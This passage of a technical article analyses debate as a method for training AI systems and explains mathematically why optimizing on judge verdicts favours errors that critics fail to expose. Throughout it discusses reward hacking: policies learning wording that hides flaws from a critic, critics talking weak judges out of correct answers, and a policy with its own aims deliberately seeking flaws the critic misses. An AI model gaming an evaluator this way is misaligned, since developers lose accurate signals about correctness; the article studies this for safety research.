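# Policies learning outputs whose flaws AI debaters fail to expose

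## How a debate verdict becomes a training reward

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people find hard to check. One system gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge, who may be less capable than either, decides whether the answer stands. Developers can use a debate to check a single answer or to train a model. In training, they turn the judge's decision into a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that received high rewards. Because the reward depends only on the judge's decision, a wrong answer receives the same reward as a right one if the opponent overlooks its flaw and the judge accepts it.

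This can go wrong when the judge, a weaker language model, accepts a wrong answer, as it did for a counting problem in a training run reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model answered 128. It reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile and that letter 9 then arrives on top, so each of the 2⁷ subsets fixes one order. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after some of the older letters are typed that afternoon. If k of the first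 seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

That run had no critic, but suppose one had read the solution and complained only about its notation, and the judge had dismissed the complaint and accepted 128. The model would have received full reward, and the next update would have made solutions of this kind more likely.

The policy is the model that developers are training to give answers. In a debate, the proposer gives and defends an answer, and the policy may play this role itself. The critic looks for flaws and presents them to the judge, a person or a model who reads the exchange and returns a verdict. A debate-derived reward is a reward computed from that verdict. An unexposed error, like the one about letter 9, is a flaw that the judge still does not recognise after the debate. The exposure rate is the share of wrong answers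 that the judge rejects after the debate.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents would learn to debate through self-play, improving by competing against copies of themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go.

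"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who could not have ranked all the destinations alone only has to settle the last point in dispute.

Irving and colleagues used an analogy to complexity theory to explain why an opponent helps. Here H(q, x) = 1 means that the judge accepts answer x to question q. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for any x with H(q, x) = 1. Once a critic can reply with y, the proposer needs an x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y the critic chooses. If the two continue to alternate for enough turns and play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial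 amount of memory), whereas a judge who only checks answers can settle problems in NP (problems whose solutions are quick to check).

The guarantee depends on the critic exposing the flaw in any flawed answer y. A real critic writes only one critique or a handful, and a flawed answer wins if none of them identifies the flaw in a way the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They also asked whether an agent might make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the other agent never points out.

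Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real test of debate, according to Quanta Magazine, so the idea rested on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. Two players revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when the pixels were random, and on 88.9% when the players chose them and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The players chose their pixels by tree search, without any training, so the experiment tested whether honest play wins the game, but not what training on the verdicts would do to a model.

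Arcadia Alignment, a research group, observes that most public experiments since then have also used debate to evaluate answers. The 2026 experiments return to the original purpose of training models. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) explicitly starts from the 2018 scheme of self-play on a zero-sum game.

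### One training step

Kenton and colleagues describe a complete training loop. The proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob, are the same model with different prompts, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen throughout.

A step begins with a competition-style mathematics question. Alice reasons in private, then writes a visible solution with a final answer. Bob reads the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The verdict should depend only on the answer's correctness, not on the quality of her reasoning. In a longer variant, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

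The researchers sample the judge eight times and give Alice a reward of r, the fraction of votes in her favor, and Bob a reward of 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum and has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Like a single vote, r estimates the probability that the judge sides with Alice, but averaging over eight votes makes the estimate less noisy. Neither reward is calculated from the true answer, so Bob gets more whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct.

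A player who exceeds the word limit also loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a response without properly formatted private reasoning scores −1 regardless of the verdict.

Then comes the update. For each question the procedure picks one turn at random, for instance Alice's solution, and samples several versions of it. It plays each version out to a verdict, with a single fresh critique apiece, and only the sampled versions of the chosen turn contribute to the change in the model. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, but the textbook form of such an update follows the gradient

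E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(x | q)],

where π(x | q) is the probability that the policy gives response x to question q, and b is a baseline such as the average reward in the group. Responses that score above the baseline become more probable and those below it less.

In an example with invented scores, the policy samples four solutions to the letter problem. Two reach the correct answer, 704, and receive 0.75 and 0.5 because Bob's objections swayed some of the votes. The other two wrongly reach 128. Bob notices the assumption about letter 9 in one, which receives 0.25, but misses it in the other, which receives 1. The average is 0.625, so the update most strongly reinforces the solution whose flaw Bob missed (+0.375) and equally discourages the one whose flaw he caught (−0.375). It also slightly discourages the correct solution that scored 0.5. The two wrong solutions differ only in their wording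 and in the critique each happened to receive. If the wording helped hide the flaw, the update trains the policy to hide it.

Bob, by contrast, has a reason to learn about letter 9, because his critique earns nothing if 128 passes all eight votes and can earn up to 1 if it exposes the error. The case for debate training depends on Bob's training keeping up with Alice's.

Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting faults in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Reward hacking is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once somebody optimizes it. A judge's verdicts may indicate correctness reliably for ordinary solutions but poorly for solutions that training has selected for their effect on that judge.

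Debate training can be compared with two simpler methods. Without Bob, the loop becomes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. If an automatic check against the known answer replaces the judge, the loop becomes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Debate is unnecessary where such a check exists, but Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because known answers let them measure the judge's mistakes. They kept those answers out of the debate rewards, and in their runs debate reduced reward hacking relative to RLAIF. Debate is intended for qualities and tasks that no program can score reliably, such as writing quality, open-ended research and the maintainability of code, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

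### Who debates, and whose answer gets the reward

The loop above uses one model in both roles. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute, and that shared weights (the same learned parameters for both players) keep their abilities matched. Sharing also saves memory, since separate weights would double the amount the two players occupy. But Kenton and colleagues point out that learning in one role may interfere with learning in the other. In their debate runs, about half of each batch trains Alice's solutions and half trains Bob's critiques.

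A developer could instead keep the policy out of the debate. The policy submits an answer, other models debate it, and the verdict becomes the policy's reward. The critic may be fixed, meaning it stays unchanged during training, or co-trained, meaning it learns alongside the policy. This arrangement loses the built-in match in ability between policy and critic that comes from using one model for both roles, so a policy can outgrow a fixed critic as it improves. Most of the training experiments of 2026 use one model for both roles, so conclusions about a separately trained policy are inferences from a different set-up.

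Debate can also produce preference data. The policy gives two answers to the same task, two debaters argue about which is better, and the judge picks one. The winning debater receives +1 and the losing one −1. The policy is then trained on the pair with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. If the debaters are assigned answers to defend, one may get the worse answer and still have an incentive to argue for it. The hope is that the exchange as a whole still gives the judge the information needed to decide. Letting the first debater choose which answer to defend would restore an incentive to pick the better one.

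Comparing pairs of answers creates another problem, because the judge has to prefer one answer even if both are wrong, and training will reinforce the winner. Comparison alone also doesn't protect the judge from exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge pairs of solutions without a debate, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. It is unclear from their experiment whether a debate over each pair would have helped.

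### Policy accuracy and judge accuracy

Irving and colleagues noted that once training is over, the game can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep Alice's first response and discard the rest. Bob, the critic, is there to improve the training signal. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie, so long as the pressure makes Alice's first answers correct. On this view, a dishonest critic is a failure only if it damages what the policy learns.

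In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, the post presenting Arcadia Alignment's results, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) use "proposer accuracy" as their final measure, meaning how often the policy is right after training, regardless of the judge's record. They worry that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. They approximate training with a less resource-intensive method, best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their version nests one search inside another, so that optimized proposals face optimized critiques. They regard success in this test as necessary for debate training to work, but not sufficient.

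Much of the earlier work concerns the quality of verdicts. Better verdicts are a means to a better policy but don't guarantee one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions where the judge saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. They tested whether the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) described a variant that trains the judge itself, against a fixed population of debaters and on questions with known answers.

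If a policy answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is right 80% of the time but its exposure rate is zero. The 20 wrong answers receive the same reward as the 80 right ones, so the reward doesn't steer the policy away from them. If a weaker policy answers only 50 correctly, and its judge accepts those 50 and rejects 45 of the 50 wrong answers, that judge is right 95% of the time. The weaker policy receives a far more useful signal for improvement, at least until it learns to give more answers like the five wrong ones the judge accepted.

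## Why optimizing for the verdict favours errors that go unexposed

Training on verdicts reinforces whatever the judge accepts, both correct answers and errors the debaters fail to expose. A standard result in reinforcement learning relates the trained policy to how often the starting model makes each kind of error, the reward each kind earns, and how hard the developers optimize.

### The reweighting formula

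A model trained on nothing but reward would ideally put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs that tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

E_π[r(a)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained policy, so π(a) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to a particular question, and r(a) is the reward for that answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy favors answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number λ is the optimization strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. The best possible policy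 under this objective is

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(λ · r(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) · exp(λ · r(a)) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues write β for 1/λ.

If π* denotes the distribution in the formula, solving the formula for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives (1/λ) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so π = π* maximizes the objective.

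For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp(λ · (r(a) − r(b))).

Only differences in reward between answers matter. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scoring error does no harm if it adds the same constant to every answer, because the answers keep their order. But the effect of even a small difference grows quickly with λ. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by 1.6 at λ = 5, by 7.4 at λ = 20 and by 55 at λ = 40.

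As λ increases, log π(a) changes at a rate equal to r(a) minus the policy's current average reward. This average plays the same role as the baseline b in the training step described earlier. An answer becomes more common only while its reward is above the average, which rises as training succeeds.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and rewards from automatic checks, since only the source of r differs. A debate verdict can also be the source. In that case, r(a) is an average over the critiques the critic might write and the votes the judge might cast, so it stays constant only if the critic and judge do. If the critic is trained alongside the policy, r(a) falls whenever the critic learns to expose another flaw in a. The formula then describes the pressure on the policy at one moment and can't predict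 a whole training run. Practical training algorithms also only approximate the objective.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Another 30% of its answers are wrong in ways that the critic exposes. These earn a reward of 0.2, because a few of the judge's votes still favour them. The last 10% are wrong in ways that the critic misses.

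If correct answers and unexposed errors both earn 0.9, their ratio stays at six to one however hard the developers optimize, and only exposed errors become rarer. Accuracy improves to 84.6% at λ = 5 and approaches six sevenths, or 85.7%, as λ grows. However, the share of errors that are unexposed rises from 25% before training to 92% at λ = 5 and 99.7% at λ = 10. Unexposed errors also grow from 10% of all answers to 14.3%. By majority vote, the judge ruled correctly on 90% of the original answers but only 85.7% of the final ones, because almost none of the answers it would reject remain.

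The outcome is much worse if unexposed errors earn slightly more than correct answers, say 1.0 against 0.9. The table gives the policy's accuracy in this case and three others. Correct answers earn 0.9 and exposed errors 0.2 in all four cases.

| Optimization strength λ | 10% unexposed, earning 0.9 | 10% unexposed, earning 1.0 | 1% unexposed, earning 1.0 | 10% unexposed, earning 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
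| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 68.8% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 44.8% | 89.0% | 97.8% |
| 40 | 85.7% | 9.9% | 52.4% | 99.7% |

Suppose 10% of answers before training contain errors that go unexposed, and these answers earn a reward of 1.0. Accuracy first rises to 78.2%, near λ = 3.8, as exposed errors become rare. It peaks when the average reward reaches 0.9, the reward for a correct answer, because correct answers then start to score below average. By λ = 13.9 the policy is no more accurate than before training. The average reward keeps rising throughout, from 0.70 at the start to 0.96 at λ = 20 and 0.99 at λ = 40, so developers who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

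A better critic delays the fall in accuracy. If it cuts unexposed errors to 1% of answers, leaving exposed errors at 39%, accuracy peaks at 96.3%, returns to 60% only near λ = 37, and drops to 12.9% by λ = 60. Each tenfold reduction in unexposed errors delays the fall by only about 23 units of λ. Halving the advantage of unexposed errors over correct answers, from 0.1 to 0.05, doubles the λ at which accuracy returns to its starting level, whatever the share of unexposed errors.

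In this example, accuracy never falls as long as no wrong answer earns more than the correct ones. If unexposed errors earn the same reward as correct answers, accuracy levels off at 85.7%. It approaches 100% only if every wrong answer earns less, as in the last column. Accuracy can fall even when correct answers earn more on average. When unexposed errors make up 10% of answers and earn 1.0, wrong answers average 0.4 and correct ones 0.9, yet every answer with the top score is wrong. Real correct answers don't all earn the same reward, and at high λ accuracy depends on whether the highest-scoring answer to each question is correct.

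Accuracy of 60% could also mean that the model always solves six questions in ten and never solves the other four. The formula reweights answers to each question separately, so on the four unsolved questions it can't raise accuracy and only replaces wrong answers that the critic exposes with wrong answers that the critic misses. Actual training can raise accuracy on those questions, because the policy uses the same parameters for every question, so both skills and ways of getting errors past the critic can carry over from one question to another.

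### How a correct answer can earn less than a wrong one

In the letter problem, the wrong solution assumes each subset of letters has only one possible typing order, whereas a correct solution has to count the possible orders for each subset and add them up. A weak judge may find the shorter, wrong argument easier to accept, and a critic has more steps to attack in the longer, correct one. Because the critic is rewarded for any rejection, it may also talk the judge out of a correct answer with a spurious critique. When Kenton and colleagues did trial runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic won on almost all prompts.

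Wrong answers can also benefit from a critic's mistakes. Arcadia Alignment noticed that when a critic makes several false claims before pointing out the real flaw, the judge doubts that criticism too.

A selection effect also favours unexposed errors, because they are by definition the wrong answers that got past the judge, whereas correct answers include badly explained ones. A wrong solution also doesn't have to fit the facts of the problem, so it can take whatever form the judge finds convincing. Training can favour an error if just one such solution scores higher than the best correct solution the policy can write.

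### Why the policy need not intend to deceive

The reweighting formula has no term for the policy's knowledge or goals. In the example, the starting model already makes the unexposed errors in 10% of its answers, as honest mistakes. Wahi observes that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on an evaluator's weak spot, even if nothing in the optimizer represents that weakness. He reports that in one production system, an automatic prompt revision adopted the vocabulary that a model judge favored. The share of outputs that passed the judge's check on their stated rationale rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

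Best-of-n selection has the same effect even though the model doesn't learn anything, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unexposed error, which then wins. In the invented example, where 10% of answers are unexposed errors that earn 1.0, the selected answer is correct if the sample contains no unexposed error and at least one correct answer. This happens with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ, so accuracy is 60% for one sample, 72% for two, 58.8% for five and 34.9% for ten. If only 1% of answers are unexposed errors, accuracy stays above 60% up to n = 50, then drops below it.

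*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. The winner tends to overpay, even if nobody deceives anyone, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

### The overoptimization curves

Researchers measured this rise and fall in language models years before the debate-training experiments of 2026. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study at OpenAI, reports the best-known measurements. Collecting enough human judgments of quality was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were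 trained to predict those labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

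R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α reflects how much true quality the optimization gains at first, and β reflects how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Researchers must fit both constants to data separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and its gain falls to zero at d = α/β. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

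For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is rougher and probably fails near zero divergence, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data produced better gold scores. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, even though a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so λ in the reweighting formula can loosely stand for the amount of training. Gao and colleagues warned, however, that the KL result may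 be sensitive to their settings.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimizing a proxy past some point lowers true reward with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, with several reward models.

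An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward can follow one of four courses: it rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the beginning. Their proof treats true reward as a function of the proxy score. In the invented example, accuracy rises steadily when unexposed errors earn 0.8, and rises and then falls when they earn 1.0. It would fall from the beginning if correct answers initially earned less than the average reward, which could happen if the critic often persuaded the judge to reject them.

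A proxy can also withstand more optimization when its makers know more about true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K helps only until K roughly equals log M. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only 40%. The predicted curve fitted the peak gains well, but plain log M often fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. A judge that is only prompted to rule on debates has no M, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

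None of these reward models was paired with a critic. The closest evidence on debate comes from Kenton and colleagues' runs with a model judge alone, where reward rose while accuracy fell, and from Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n tests, where selecting more strongly by a weak judge's scores had the same effect on some tasks.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure does not help the true goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. The plateau at 85.7% is an example of the weak law, and the fall to 9.9% is an example of the strong one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which law applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount (the tail of the error distribution).

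Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso reach a related result for training with a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When large reward errors are frequent enough (a heavy tail), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model. If such errors are rarer (a light tail), loosening the penalty allows policies of arbitrarily high quality. The reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

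That finding offers little reassurance about debate. A verdict reward always lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be extremely large, but a correct answer can't score much higher than a wrong one either. In the invented example, overrating the wrong answers so that they scored 0.1 higher than the correct ones was enough to ruin the policy.

### Which kinds of Goodhart effect apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure fails under optimization into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in debate training, but some do more damage than others.

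Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals true quality plus a random error, selecting for a high measure also selects for a positive error. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a one-point gain in the measure raises expected quality by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), which is half a point if the variances are equal. The expected gain in quality is smaller than the gain in the measure but never negative, so Gao and colleagues concluded that regressional Goodhart of this simple form could not explain the falling part of their curves.

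Debate verdicts are noisy because the judge's votes vary, and so does the critique an answer receives. A wrong solution that the judge accepts half the time will win all eight votes about once in 256 attempts. Best-of-n keeps the solution when this happens. Training over many steps largely averages out such luck, because the same solution will usually score lower next time, but it continues to reward wording that reliably hides a flaw.

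Extremal Goodhart occurs because cases with extreme scores can differ from the ordinary cases where people saw the measure work. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main reason gold scores declined, and gave answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A developer might likewise test a judge on the starting model's solutions, find its verdicts reliable, and then train the policy toward solutions that the starting model almost never wrote. The collapse in the invented example is also extremal, though it needs no new kind of answer. Reward predicts correctness well over the whole set of answers but fails completely at the top score.

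In causal Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Suppose careful solvers tend to end with a line checking their result. A judge may come to trust solutions that have this line, and training will then produce more such lines, including ones that check nothing. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects in data like theirs to look much like regressional ones, with effort going into features that add no quality.

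Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding the snakes to collect it. The bounty itself gave them a goal that conflicted with its purpose. Rewards based on debate can do this to both debaters, since the policy gains from errors that pass and the critic gains when the judge rejects a correct answer.

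The problem is more dangerous when a policy already has its own aims and chooses its behavior knowing how the measure works. It could then look for flaws that the critic misses, instead of stumbling on them through repeated sampling. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-based models too weak for such strategies and cautioned that their scaling laws might not hold once models could use them.

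## Where exposure of an error can fail

For a debate to expose an error, the critic must find the flaw and state it in a form the judge can check, and the judge must accept the objection. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the debate exposes about 51% of wrong answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Making any single step perfect raises that only to 64%. Exposure also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step, so if the judge accepts only 20% of the sound objections it reads, the debate exposes at most 20% of wrong answers, however good the critic is.

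These are averages over many errors. As training removes the errors that the debate catches, the errors that the debate misses make up a larger share of those that remain, so the exposure rate falls even if the critic and the judge stay as good as they were.

The measured exposure rate can also be higher than the three steps alone would produce, because judges sometimes reject a wrong answer for a bad reason.

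### Finding the flaw

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n tests included ten programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. On five of the problems, accuracy improved when the critic could use the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one. The stronger critiques on these problems were better at computing a numerical counterexample, a specific input on which the program gives the wrong output.

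In one problem, a token starts at the hub of a tree with N arms of M vertices each and moves to a random neighbor at every step. The program has to output the expected number of steps until the token has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, for the problem statement's sample case of N = 2 and M = 2. For two arms, the correct answer is 5M², because the token needs an average of M² steps to reach the end of one arm and another 4M² to reach the end of the other. The formula gives 4M² + 2M, which is right only at M = 2, the sample case.

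Two critiques tested the formula with N = 2 and M = 1. The first calculated 6 steps, the same as the formula, so it argued instead that such a simple formula was unlikely to be right in general. The judge then put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.59. The second critique calculated 4 steps and reported a mismatch, and the probability dropped to zero. The true value is 5, so the formula does fail on this input. But the second critique reached that conclusion through a miscalculation, which the judge didn't catch and which would have made a correct formula look wrong too.

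On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample. The task was to find the largest output a factory can reach by buying two types of machine within a budget. The program used ternary search to find the cheapest mix of machines. This method repeatedly discards a third of the range and is reliable only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. Because machines come in whole numbers, the cost jumps up and down instead. The critique identified this flaw, but by its own account the search gave the right result in both of its numerical examples, including the one labelled a concrete failing case.

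The program fails on a small case. Suppose one type of machine makes 10 units and costs 10, another makes 3 units and costs 3, and the budget is 12. Four of the smaller machines would make 12 units, but the program discards that option during its search and reports 10. A judge could check this with a few lines of arithmetic. On this problem, giving the critic more attempts lowered the policy's accuracy, because the critiques that the judge found most convincing came no closer to proving the error.

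Arcadia Alignment switched off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for counterexamples in the same text that the judge read. A critic that can try inputs in private would probably find more.

### Information that the critic lacks

A capable critic can still miss an error if it can't see the evidence. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate in 2018, called this the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer has to evaluate an action without all the information the agent had when choosing it. Suppose a policy analyzes a dataset in ten ways and reports only the one that supports its conclusion. Every sentence in the report may be true, and a critic that sees only the report has nothing specific to object to.

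When one model plays both roles, the two players have learned the same things, but they may still see different information during the task. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, Bob reads Alice's visible solution but not her private reasoning. This is a small disadvantage in mathematics, since the question contains everything he needs to redo the work. It would be a much larger one if Alice had searched the web or run code whose results Bob couldn't see.

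In the reading-comprehension debates of Arnesen, Rein and Michael, the judge lacks the story but both debaters have it, so either can quote the passage that refutes the other. Good results in that setting don't carry over to a critic who also lacks the passage.

### Errors that similar models share

When one model plays both proposer and critic, the critic may share the misconception that produced the error. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a pilot debate in which Qwen3.5-122B played both roles on an olympiad problem about 25 students and some candy. The proposer read the problem as allowing any grouping of the students, added 0 + 1 + … + 24 and wrongly answered 300. The critic called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. The arithmetic was correct, but the critic had adopted the proposer's reading of the problem without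 testing it.

The damage from a critic's misses depends on whether they are random. If a critic has a one-in-five chance of overlooking any given flaw, three independent critiques find 99.2% of flaws. If it always overlooks the same fifth, three critiques find 80%, the same as one, and the policy earns reward every time it makes an error in that fifth.

A critic that shares a model with the answer's author can still often recognize errors it could have made itself. In the main experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the debater models solved 60–74% of the problems when alone, but as critics they scored 76–91% at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, especially on logic puzzles, and seldom invented objections.

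Judges can share errors as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assembled panels of three or seven judges and prompted some to hold a true belief about a topic and others a false one. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, the panel's vote after a debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding judges couldn't correct an error that most of the panel held.

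Discussion among the judges helped only in mixed panels. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that drew on several companies' models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical judges. In the identical panels, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show what happens once judges share a mistake, but not how often similar models make the same mistake.

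### Stating the flaw so that the judge can check it

A critic's most useful contribution is often a small claim that the judge can test without solving the whole problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their experiments, gives a programming task as an example. The program has to build a rooted tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's code treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. But the whole tree is itself a subtree of size n, and each of the other n − 1 vertices adds at least 1, so the sum can't be below 2n − 1.

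Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the code. When the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input that breaks the program, the judge rederived the minimum, traced n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the code.

Some objections are valid but don't settle the verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the judge rules only on the final answer. If one debater exposes a gap in the other's reasoning, the other's answer may still be right, but the judge can no longer rely on that reasoning to check it. The judge may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming one bad step and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

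For a related reason, Elasky and colleagues dropped mathematics problems graded on their final answers. Their models kept reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published only months before, so refuting an argument didn't show that its answer was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limit on critiques can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth. A critic can also fail to locate an error, as happens with the long obfuscated arguments that the next section discusses.

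In 2022, before the current debate experiments, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied the difference between recognizing a flaw and explaining it. They compared how well models judge an answer's quality with how well they criticize it, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they don't describe in their critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticize, so using a larger model in both roles improves the critic and makes its task harder.

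Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this gap. Bob's reward had stopped rising early in their debate runs, and they wanted to know whether he could still improve. They froze Alice and trained only Bob, this time with access to the true answers. In one run, Bob earned reward for correctly judging whether Alice's solution was right. In the other, he earned it only if the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote, so he had to defend her correct solutions as well as refute her wrong ones.

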